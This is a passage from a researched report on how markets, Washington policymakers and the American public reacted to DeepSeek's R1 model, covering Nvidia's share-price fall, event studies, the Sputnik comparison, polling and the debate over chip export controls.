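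### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Javier Correonero, an analyst at Morningstar, said that before R1, the case for investing in the AI supply chain had been that more spending led to better models. Technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on that basis. If DeepSeek could train a model of similar quality for a few million dollars, those companies might be planning to buy too many chips, and would need fewer data centres and less electricity.

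Nvidia's share price could fall by 17 per cent without investors being sure of this. A share price is roughly an average of the company's value across possible futures, weighted by how likely investors think each one is. If investors came to think there was a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's future profits would be half what they had expected, the price should fall by about a sixth.

The argument's premise was weak, however, because V3's cost was only about a year ahead of the existing trend of falling costs. Nvidia's customers knew that training was getting cheaper and were buying more chips anyway. The shocked investors seem to have compared V3's $5.6 million cost with the budgets of whole companies.

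The argument also assumed that people would keep using about the same amount of AI. The usual reply is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using for many more purposes. More efficient AI models could increase the demand for compute in the same way.

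Whether it does depends on how strongly people respond to price. Suppose that the compute needed for each answer falls by a factor of k, and that the price falls by the same factor. Economists call the strength of the response the elasticity of demand, written ε. If it is constant, the number of answers people want rises by a factor of k^ε, and the total compute they use changes by a factor of:

k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)

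With a tenfold improvement, total compute falls by about two-thirds if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and roughly triples if it is 1.5. Buyers and sellers of Nvidia shares therefore disagreed largely about whether the elasticity was above or below 1, and in January 2025 nobody had a good estimate of it.

Several analysts were immediately optimistic. The investment bank Cantor wrote that progress in AI would most likely lead to the industry "wanting more compute, not less", and recommended buying Nvidia. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, also argued on the Monday that R1 might not be the danger to Nvidia that many assumed. Brian Colello of Morningstar made a different argument that does not depend on the Jevons paradox. He believed demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so customers would keep buying all they could get. If there is a queue for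 a product, a moderate fall in demand shortens the queue before it reduces sales. Colello kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. By that estimate, the shares were about 10 per cent too expensive on the Friday and 9 per cent too cheap on the Monday.

Later figures support the optimists. Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the last quarter it had reported before the fall, according to Fortune (2024). It rose to $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025, $57.0 billion in the quarter to October, when Nvidia announced that cloud chips had sold out, and $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Taboga also gives estimates of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different AI models. Traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week R1 came out to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to the closed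 models of the four leading American developers fell from 64 to 23 per cent, but use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use and warn that software developers are probably over-represented among its customers. Part of its growth also comes from customers who moved there from elsewhere.

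Taboga describes the rise in Nvidia's revenue as the Jevons paradox in practice, which may be right, but the figures do not establish it. AI models also became much more capable, and developers began to use them as agents that work through long tasks and consume many more tokens. This would have raised demand for chips even if models had not become cheaper. Isolating the Jevons effect would require knowing how many chips Nvidia would have sold if models had improved but their prices had stayed the same. The figures do show that the fall in demand that investors feared in January 2025 did not happen.

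### What the event studies found

An event study tries to separate the effect of a piece of news on a share price from the ordinary movements of the market. The researcher first uses past data to estimate how a share usually moves with the market, and then compares its actual return with the prediction:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and the market falls by 2 per cent, its predicted return is −3 per cent. If the share actually falls by 10 per cent, its abnormal return is −7 per cent. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window, gives the cumulative abnormal return. The method works best when the news arrives at a known moment and nothing else important happens in the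 window, but neither condition was fully met for R1.

Taboga, who published his comparison in October 2026, reports price changes without this adjustment, over the one trading day from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January. Semiconductor shares worldwide fell by 12.0 per cent and technology shares by 4.2 per cent, but the world index of all shares fell by only 0.9 per cent. He warns that companies were also reporting earnings at the time and that the figures are not estimates of R1's effect. His caution is justified for the broad index, since the S&P 500 also fell by 1.5 per cent around the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, when several other things were happening.

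Investors also had other news to consider on 27 January 2025. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) mentions upcoming interest-rate decisions and Trump's threat the day before to put tariffs on Colombian goods. It seems unlikely that either drove down shares in chip designers and nuclear plant owners while most other shares rose. This pattern of losses across companies is much better evidence that R1 was responsible than the fall in any index.

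Zhao tested whether companies that use AI gained even as its suppliers lost, as would be expected if R1 made AI cheaper. Zhao took 3,474 American companies, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips, and searched transcripts of their calls with investors in 2023 and 2024 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". Zhao classed the 733 companies that had mentioned generative AI at least once as highly exposed. Between 21 and 28 January, after adjustments for the market, company size and other characteristics, their shares outperformed the others' by about 1.2 per cent. The excluded AI developers and computer and chip makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent over the same days.

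Zhao's additional tests are fairly reassuring. The difference persisted for at least a month. Zhao found no such difference in the six trading days before the release, or when companies were sorted by how much they talked about tariffs instead of AI. Trump's announcement of the $500 billion venture is an obvious rival explanation, because it came at the start of the window and might have lifted any company associated with AI. But the high-exposure group also did better in a shorter window, from 24 to 28 January, which excludes the days just after the announcement.

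There are still reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Nvidia's fall pulled down the market index used as the benchmark, so the model predicts a loss on 27 January for any company that usually moves with technology shares. A company whose share price did not change therefore appears to have gained. Software companies also tend to rise and fall together, so the 3,474 companies provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated companies would. Zhao multiplies the 1.2 per cent by the high-exposure companies' total value to get a gain of about $200 billion. This is probably too high, because the effect was stronger among small companies and most of the value belongs to large ones. Because the paper is preliminary work by a doctoral student, it is modest evidence that investors expected the users of AI to benefit.

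The evidence from China is weaker still. Zhao found a larger effect among Chinese companies. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (2025), a nine-page conference paper on 152 AI companies listed in China, reports short-term gains followed by a partial correction. Because its sample includes only AI companies, the paper cannot show whether they did better than similar companies with no connection to AI.

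Investors normally treat a better model as good news for companies tied to AI. Borri and colleagues measured how closely each company's shares followed the growth of AI use. Around the release of new models from the leading developers, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days. R1 was unusual because its low reported cost seems to have outweighed the good news for companies that sold chips.

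### Recovery, spending plans and new models

On Tuesday 28 January Nvidia regained about $259 billion, or 44 per cent of Monday's loss. By the following Monday the shares were lower than on the day of the fall. According to ConvexTrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2025*, they reached $140.11 in February but dropped to $94.31 on 4 April, just after Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. They did not pass their 24 January level until June, and they reached $207.04 in October.

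The recovery took nearly five months, and the tariffs make it impossible to say how long the doubts about DeepSeek lasted on their own. In the market as a whole, those doubts soon passed. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concluded in *Markets caught in cross-currents* (2025) that a few bouts of nervousness over AI and tariffs had not upset investors' generally positive mood.

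The companies that bought most of Nvidia's chips did not cut their spending plans. Mark Zuckerberg had said on 24 January that Meta expected to invest up to $65 billion in 2025. In the first week of February, Alphabet told investors that it would spend about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion. These companies had good reason to study DeepSeek's methods and knew their own need for chips better than outside investors did, so their decisions were more informative than the share prices. They also had reasons to keep spending even if the sceptics were partly right, since each feared falling behind the others. A year later, investors had begun to worry about the size of these budgets again. BIS (2026) reports that large American technology shares became volatile despite strong earnings, partly because of guidance on higher capital spending.

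American developers also changed their products, though not always because of R1. Mercer and colleagues report that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days, and they describe its o3-mini reasoning model, released on 31 January, as a response to DeepSeek. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and had planned to release it around the end of January. R1 may have affected the model's price and publicity more than the model itself.

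The release of open-weight models looks more like a real change of strategy. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. An article reproduced by Tufts University cites a calculation by the researcher Nathan Lambert that developers had downloaded gpt-oss faster than any competing Chinese model. Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 models in December, along with some of the training data. Taboga counts Google's Gemma models as part of the same movement, but Google had been releasing those since 2024, and Meta had offered open-weight models even longer. He compares the strategy to that of software companies since the 1990s, which learned to give away one product and charge for the services around it. Nvidia has the clearest interest in giving models away, because people who run them still need chips.

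### What share prices say about national power

A share price reflects investors' estimate of a company's future profits, which can fall while the company's country grows stronger. If R1 had shown that good AI needed far fewer chips, American businesses, laboratories and armed forces could have had more AI for the same money, since DeepSeek had published its methods. Nvidia's shareholders would have lost a great deal. The gains would have appeared, if at all, as small rises in the share prices of thousands of other companies, which is roughly what Zhao found.

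The losses on 27 January are also better explained by industry than by nationality. Shares in TSMC of Taiwan, ASML of the Netherlands and SoftBank of Japan fell along with Nvidia's, while Apple's and Meta's rose. DeepSeek had no listed shares, so its gains did not appear in any share price. Shanghai's main index slipped by 0.1 per cent and Hong Kong's rose by 0.7 per cent, so investors do not seem to have been betting that economic power was moving to China. Chinese share prices are a poor guide to this in any case. BIS's *Tech stock performance around the globe* (2025) attributes the difference between American and Chinese technology shares to earnings prospects, business models, regulation and the extra return that investors demand for risk, and finds that AI does not fully explain it.

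Investors who sold technology shares on 27 January bought safer assets, including the Japanese yen and the Swiss franc, as Delevingne and Indyk reported in *China’s AI drive hits tech stocks, boosts safe havens*. They also bought US government bonds, and the yield on ten-year bonds fell from 4.62 to 4.52 per cent. People who thought that R1 put the security of the United States in doubt would probably not have lent its government money for ten years at a lower rate that day, but this is weak evidence because nervous investors buy these bonds out of habit.

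## How Washington read the release in its first months

Politicians and policy analysts were deciding what R1 meant for the United States while investors were assessing its effect on chip sales. Most of the remarks that people still quote date from 26 to 31 January 2025, when few of the speakers could have studied DeepSeek's papers closely.

### The first week

On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 had persuaded many Americans that they were falling behind. FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, calls Andreessen a White House adviser, so his remark had some political weight. Others did not believe DeepSeek. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik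 moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes a 24 January post in which Neal Khosla, an American technology executive, called the company a "state psyop" that was faking its low costs to hurt American competitors.

President Trump responded on Monday evening, after the markets had closed, at a dinner for House Republicans in Florida. In the American Presidency Project's transcript, his remarks on DeepSeek take up about 200 words near the end of a very long speech. He said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which became the famous line. But he also called it a positive several times, because American companies could adopt the cheaper method and get the same result for less money. This was close to the view of the analysts who expected cheaper AI to help its users. He added "if it's true", since nobody really knew. He then announced four executive orders on the armed forces, none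 of which concerned AI. They covered missile defence, transgender troops, teaching about race and Covid vaccination.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was harsher about China than Trump that day, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). On Tuesday Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications. She also accused the Biden administration of having "sat on its hands", although it had written the chip export controls, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). A wire report carried by GMA Network noted that she did not indicate whether any action would follow the review. Reuters' *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security* adds that Trump's adviser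 on AI and cryptocurrency thought DeepSeek might have stolen intellectual property.

The clearest request for action came from both parties in Congress. On 29 January John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, who led the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Mike Waltz, the national security adviser. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025) summarises their main request, a review of whether to restrict the chips that DeepSeek relied on. In the letter itself, also published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), they claim that DeepSeek's model "made extensive use of Nvidia's H20 chip". DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which were already banned. It may well have used H20s to answer users' questions, but the two members based their request partly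 on a doubtful account of how DeepSeek had built the model.

In their public annual threat assessment of March 2025, the intelligence agencies judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This was hardly a reaction to R1, since the Chinese government had set the 2030 target in a 2017 plan. The next year's assessment gave AI more prominence and identified China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That wording suggests the agencies still thought the United States was ahead.

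### Whether the American lead was gone

Hetzner wrote on 27 January that R1 suggested China had caught up and might be about to overtake the United States. American companies had more money and better chips, which people had thought gave them their lead. The best argument for Hetzner's view is that if a small company could match o1 with neither, those advantages were worth much less than people had assumed, and other Chinese companies could presumably do the same.

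Kat Duffy, one of several fellows quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (2025), argued that China could win much of the AI market without having the best model. She said most countries want useful AI soon and have little interest in ever larger models or in AGI. Existing chips and open models can meet much of that need. By forcing Chinese developers to work with fewer chips, the United States risked making China the leader in the cheap, efficient systems that most of the world would choose.

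Huw Roberts argued the opposite in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argued that the chip controls had not yet had their full effect, since DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the October 2023 rule, and that Western companies could copy DeepSeek's methods and run them on far more chips. Roberts concluded that China was unlikely to pass the United States in the medium term if more computing power kept producing better models.

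Roberts acknowledged that this condition was uncertain at the time. But direct evidence also supported the view that the lead was intact. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, a month before R1 came out.

The FDD brief combined the two views, treating R1 as a serious challenge that the United States could meet with tighter chip controls and more electricity for data centres. It also claimed that DeepSeek had apparently timed the release for Trump's first week in office to shake confidence in American AI. Its only evidence is the date. Moonshot released its own reasoning model on the same day, and Chinese companies had an ordinary reason to finish work that week because the Lunar New Year holiday began on 28 January. Investors also took a week to react, which DeepSeek could not have counted on if it was trying to cause a panic.

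Those who said the American lead was gone and those who said it remained disagreed less than their language suggests. DeepSeek was about four months behind with R1 and about eight with V4 in 2026, so the United States still led, but by much less than most people had assumed. Those who said the lead was gone were right in the narrower sense that no American company could expect to keep a new ability to itself for long.

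### The argument for cooperation

A few writers thought a shorter lead was a reason to compete less. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compared AI competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. They argued that a runner who starts half a mile from the finish should race an opponent who has ten miles to go, but that two runners who start level should call the race off if they can agree to.

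The reasoning can be written as a condition. Let p be a country's chance of winning, W the value of winning, L the cost of losing and C the value of an agreement to share the technology. Racing is better than agreeing only if:

pW − (1 − p)L > C, or equivalently p > (C + L) ÷ (W + L)

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and an agreement is worth half as much as winning, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 87.5 per cent. An American official who believed in a secure two-year lead might have put the chance that high, but probably should not have after seeing R1. Aversion to risk raises the threshold further.

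Goldstein and Salib also consider a race with momentum, in which each extra bit of lead is worth more than the last, perhaps because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. They argue that even in such a race, two tied competitors gain little from a small push ahead, since the first steps are worth the least and the rival can match them. This part of the argument is less convincing. In economists' models of patent races, competition is often fiercest when the companies are tied, because a little more effort can then decide who wins. Goldstein and Salib themselves accept that tied competitors should race as hard as they can if they cannot call off the race.

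Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on whether China and the United States could make an agreement and trust it. They propose a joint laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive, that would stay ahead of every other developer. Each government would worry that the other was secretly running a better project. Goldstein and Salib answer that the most powerful systems will need industrial facilities too large to hide, and that inspectors would only have to monitor the most advanced projects. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips make this harder to believe for models at R1's level, though possibly not for much stronger ones.

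Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations thought DeepSeek's ability to build on other developers' work showed that first-mover advantages might be limited for this generation of models. If a rival can catch up within months, less is at stake in being first, which weakens the case for both a desperate race and an elaborate treaty. Horowitz limited his claim to current models, and an AI that could greatly accelerate its own development might be different.

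The administration showed no interest in cooperation. At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice-President JD Vance said the United States led in AI and intended to keep its lead. The American delegation declined to sign the joint declaration that China and dozens of other countries endorsed.

### How well the Sputnik comparison fits

After Sputnik, the government at first tried to calm the public. President Eisenhower said five days after the launch that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". But the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite in November, and in December an American rocket carrying a satellite exploded on its launch pad. In 1958, Roberts recounts, Eisenhower argued that a lasting gap in space technology would threaten American leadership and security.

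The government then acted quickly. In February 1958 it created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run ambitious military research. In July Eisenhower signed the law that established NASA. In September he signed another that provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Congress also voted more than a billion dollars in extra defence spending, much of it for missiles and bombers. Some of the military programmes were already under way. The United States had been developing long-range missiles for several years and had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite.

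| | After Sputnik, 1957–58 | After R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival had shown | The first satellite, launched by a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to America | A model about level with o1, four months later, with its methods published |
| New agencies | ARPA and NASA | None; the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute CAISI |
| Money for basic science | Congress more than doubled the National Science Foundation's budget | The White House proposed cutting it by more than half; Congress largely refused |
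| Education | A major spending law | An executive order on teaching AI in schools |
| Weapons | Faster missile programmes | No programme announced in response |
| Main source of new investment | The federal government | Private companies |

The first row explains much of the rest. Sputnik was direct evidence of a military threat, and Americans could not use its rocket the way they could download and use R1. In 1957 the government was also almost the only customer for large rockets, so public money had to fund any response. In 2025 American companies were already planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and a president who wanted more AI could simply encourage them.

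Roberts defined a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities, and R1 does not meet that definition. He thought a real one might come in either of two ways. Chinese companies might use cheap AI throughout the economy and slowly build a large productivity advantage, or Chinese scientists might succeed with a quite different approach to AI while American companies concentrated on ever larger models. In the first case, there might be no single day on which Americans noticed. Like Sputnik, though, R1 showed Americans that they had underestimated what a rival could do.

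The less flattering part of the history is the "missile gap". Sputnik showed that Soviet engineers could build one very large rocket, but many American officials and politicians concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the intelligence agencies to estimate that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

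In January 2025, people could easily have repeated the mistake of inferring a large stock of weapons from one demonstration of skill. R1 proved that one Chinese company had excellent engineers, but it did not show how many chips China had, and a country needs a great many to serve AI to its businesses and armed forces. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations sensibly advised that week that it was premature to weaken the chip controls while so many facts about DeepSeek's computing power were missing. He acknowledged that the facts might eventually favour stronger controls.

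### Stargate and the AI Action Plan

Several of the measures that people now associate with R1 were under way before the alarm. The clearest case is Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Trump announced it on 21 January in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), one day after R1 came out and five days before Andreessen's post. The American press had already reported on a proposed data centre named Stargate in March 2024. The venture was also privately funded, unlike the government spending programmes that followed Sputnik.

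Trump had also acted on regulation and exports before the panic, so his promise in Florida to "unleash our tech companies" described a policy he already had. On 20 January he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety and ordered the export control review that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi later asked Waltz to use. On 23 January he ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days.

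The plan came out on 23 July 2025, but it was ordered before the alarm over R1, so R1 could have influenced its contents but not the decision to have a plan. Its main proposals, to remove regulations and build data centres and power supplies faster, match what Trump had promised in his first week. A year after the panic, the German broadcaster DW presented the plan as part of the rivalry that DeepSeek had opened, and quoted its opening claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

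R1's influence on the plan is most likely in the section on open-weight models, which says that such models could become global standards in business and research, giving them strategic value, and that America needs leading ones founded on American values. In 2024, Washington had mostly argued about whether publishing weights would help China. That July, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models but wanted to keep watching for dangers. Once DeepSeek was giving away a model as good as o1, restricting American open models would have done little to keep the technology from China and would have given developers elsewhere more reason to build on Chinese ones. OpenAI used R1 in this sort of argument in its March 2025 submission for the plan, which said DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

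Meta and many American investors had been lobbying for open models for years, so R1 does not deserve all the credit. The plan's practical steps were modest. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses in adopting open models, but no large public fund for building them. Under the plan, CAISI would also test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Its evaluation of DeepSeek that September followed from the plan and is probably the measure most directly traceable to R1, apart from the separate arguments over chip rules and bans on the app.

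### What the public thought

No pollster seems to have asked Americans who led in AI just before R1 and again just after. The closest substitute is an annual survey for the Reagan Institute, a Washington think tank, in which about 2,500 adults say whether the United States or China is superior in various fields. The table shows the percentage who chose the United States minus the percentage who chose China. The figures come from the *Reagan National Defense Survey* (Reagan Institute, 2023), the *November 2024 Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation & Institute National Defense Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), and the *November 2025 Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation & Institute National Defense Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025).

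| Field | Autumn 2023 | November 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | −3 | +9 | +1 |
| Cyber capabilities | −9 | −6 | −5 |
| Economic strength | +6 | +18 | +18 |
| Diplomatic influence | +29 | +36 | +33 |

The perceived American advantage in AI fell by 8 points in the year that included R1. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a change of more than 4 to 6 points, depending on whether pollsters asked the whole sample or half of it. The fall was also the largest among the ten fields surveyed in both years, so a general loss of confidence in the country does not explain it. R1 is a plausible cause, though other Chinese models came out in the same period.

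The public had never shared the experts' belief that the United States had a two-year lead. In 2023, slightly more Americans thought China was superior in AI than thought the United States was. By late 2025, opinion had roughly returned to where it was two years earlier. R1 surprised specialists and investors much more than it could have surprised the average voter.

Polls taken soon after the panic found concern but no great alarm. *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (Issues & Insights, 2025) reports a survey of 1,478 adults on 29–31 January, in which 60 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that China might surpass the United States in AI and 54 per cent wanted the government to invest more. In a 2023 Reagan Institute survey, 79 per cent were concerned about falling behind China technologically. The questions differ too much to show that concern had fallen, but the results give no sign of a surge.

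*National Tracking Poll #2502037* (2025), which the polling company Morning Consult ran in mid-February for the advocacy group ARI, found that 47 per cent of respondents saw Chinese progress mainly as a security threat and 30 per cent as an economic one. The question assumed that China had caught up with the United States, so the answers do not show which country people thought was ahead. In the same poll, less than three weeks after Nvidia's record loss, 40 per cent had heard of ChatGPT but not of DeepSeek. Others were happy to use the Chinese product, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that DeepSeek's app topped both Google's and Apple's download charts.

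More recent polls contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, while 18 per cent called them equal and 33 per cent were unsure. In a 2026 poll by the British firm Public First, reported by Futurism, 51 per cent of Americans chose their own country and 24 per cent chose China. Pew offered "equally advanced" as an answer and Public First apparently did not, but this would explain the gap only if about three-quarters of Pew's "equal" and unsure respondents really favoured the United States. More probably, many people have no settled opinion, and their answers depend on how the pollster asks the question.

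## The argument over chip export controls, 2025 to 2026

After R1, officials in Washington had to decide whether to tighten, loosen or abandon the chip export controls. By the end of January 2025, people had cited R1 in support of each option. They broadly agreed about what DeepSeek had built but disagreed about how long such controls take to work and how Chinese developers would have done without them.

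### Whether the controls had failed or backfired

The simplest argument was that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come within months of the best American model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took roughly this view when he called the controls a failure in May 2025. But R1 alone does not show whether the controls slowed DeepSeek. If the company could have bought any chip it liked, it might have matched o1 sooner, or passed it.

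The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argued that the controls may have sped up China's AI progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. For this to be true, the shortage must have led engineers to savings they would not otherwise have found, and those savings must more than make up for the missing chips. If the controls divide a company's supply of compute by c, and the shortage leads it to get g times as much out of each chip, then the controls have backfired only when g is greater than c.

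Some evidence suggests that the shortage had an effect. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, a step engineers take when connections are slow. But V3's largest saving came from using a small share of its parameters for each token, which would appeal to anyone who pays for chips, even without a shortage. American developers with far more hardware were cutting their costs too.

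V3 cost perhaps a third to a half of what the trend predicted, so g was probably no more than about 3, even if the shortage caused all of the saving. Nobody has measured c for DeepSeek. In July 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the international leaders for the same result, which gives little reason to think that nearly two years of controls had made them unusually efficient.

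A longer-term version of the argument concerns the chips themselves. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models, describes how scarcity has pushed Chinese developers towards efficient models and Chinese-made chips. It suggests that the centre of the AI industry could eventually move to China. If so, the controls would have created the competitor they were meant to hold back. This depends on how many chips China can make, and there was little good evidence about that in early 2025.

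### The case for tighter controls

Defenders of the controls answered that R1 came too early to test them. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed DeepSeek's chip supply to gaps in the rules, including chips designed to comply with them, stockpiles and smuggling. Roberts of RUSI made a similar point. The dates support them, since the October 2023 rule could hardly have affected a model trained on chips bought before it.

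This explains R1 well but is a risky way to defend a policy, because the rules will probably always have some gap that a defender could point to after every Chinese success. The argument is stronger if its supporters say when they expect the American lead to start growing.

Dario Amodei's essay of 29 January came closer to doing that. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces its main passages with some objections. Amodei argued that R1 had made the controls "even more existentially important", in roughly these steps:

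1. When training becomes more efficient, developers spend the savings on better models. Cheaper training therefore does not reduce their demand for chips.
2. Training models to reason was new, and nobody had yet spent much on it, so for a while several companies could do it well.
3. AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
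4. A company can smuggle or stockpile tens of thousands of chips, but it would be very hard to hide the purchase of millions.
5. Well-enforced controls could therefore decide whether China had such systems at all. If it did not, the United States and its allies would be alone in having them for a time, and might turn that into a lasting advantage.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei as calling the situation a "crossover point" and writing that it "will rapidly cease to be true" that several companies could make good reasoning models. That prediction has held up badly so far. More than a year later, NIST still put DeepSeek only about eight months behind. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said DeepSeek might now belong among the handful of companies able to train leading models. He called that a milestone, though he thought people were overreacting.

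The LessWrong post objects to the fifth step, arguing that if such powerful models appeared, China and others could steal the first ones almost immediately. The best reply, which the post also gives, is that a thief without enough chips could run only a few copies. Amodei's argument therefore depends on controls that limit how much AI China can run, as well as what it can train.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* also argued that AI would become much more powerful between 2025 and 2027, making a lead in chips more valuable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* stated the underlying assumption that the controls are really about AI, and predicted that a leading model would need perhaps millions of chips by 2030, compared with about 25,000 for GPT-4.

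Whether greater efficiency helps or hurts the controls depends on what they are for. If every chip does four times as much work, a country with ten times as many chips still does ten times as much work. Controls that limit the amount of AI a country can run do not lose their force as methods improve. But a rival trying to reach a fixed level of ability needs fewer chips every year. If it has k times less compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the controls delay it by:

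delay in years = ln k ÷ ln r

If a rival has a tenth of the compute, and the compute needed to reach a given ability falls fourfold each year, the rival reaches that ability about 1.7 years later. Controls can therefore delay a rival's development of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. Amodei's case is strongest if a delay of a year or two would matter a great deal.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) drew a similar distinction that spring. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but argued that the real American advantage was the total number of chips. NIST's tests suggest that the prediction somewhat overestimated Chinese models, but the emphasis on chip quantity seems right.

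### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia interpreted R1 differently. On the day its shares fell, it praised the model and said that DeepSeek's computing had complied with the export rules and that running such models takes large numbers of Nvidia chips. In later arguments for selling to China, Huang said that Chinese developers would build AI in any case. If they used Nvidia chips, he argued, they would keep relying on CUDA and their money would pay for American research, but if they could not, Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up that market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

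Huang's argument has some force, since software habits are hard to change. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. But this preference also weakens Huang's case, because if Huawei's chips are a poor substitute, denying China Nvidia's chips hurts China more in the meantime. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to move to domestic chips whatever the United States decided, so American sales might only have delayed the change.

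Both men had money at stake, because Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and Huang's sells the chips. This is a reason to check their premises against other evidence.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek would not have needed illegal chips to train V3 as its published account describes, since the H800s it reported were enough. DeepSeek later confirmed that it had also used A100s for early experiments on a smaller model. It could buy H20s legally until April 2025.

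The dispute is about whether DeepSeek had banned H100s, as some outsiders believed. In June 2025 a senior American official, whom Reuters did not name, said that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of them and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get round the controls. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the official offered no public proof and any other finding would have embarrassed Nvidia.

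In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. News reports linked the case to DeepSeek, but the authorities did not say that DeepSeek had received the servers.

R1 shows that the 2022 export rule was badly written, which the Biden administration had already accepted when it replaced the rule in 2023. DeepSeek may well have had some smuggled chips for research or for serving users, but it could have trained R1 without them, so R1 does not show that smuggling defeated the controls.

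Liang's July 2024 complaint about the chip bans is better evidence that the controls had some effect. He was speaking to a Chinese interviewer six months before Americans began arguing about his company, and he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, though he might have hoped for more help from the Chinese government. His remark does not show how much faster DeepSeek would have progressed with more chips.

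### Training a model and running it

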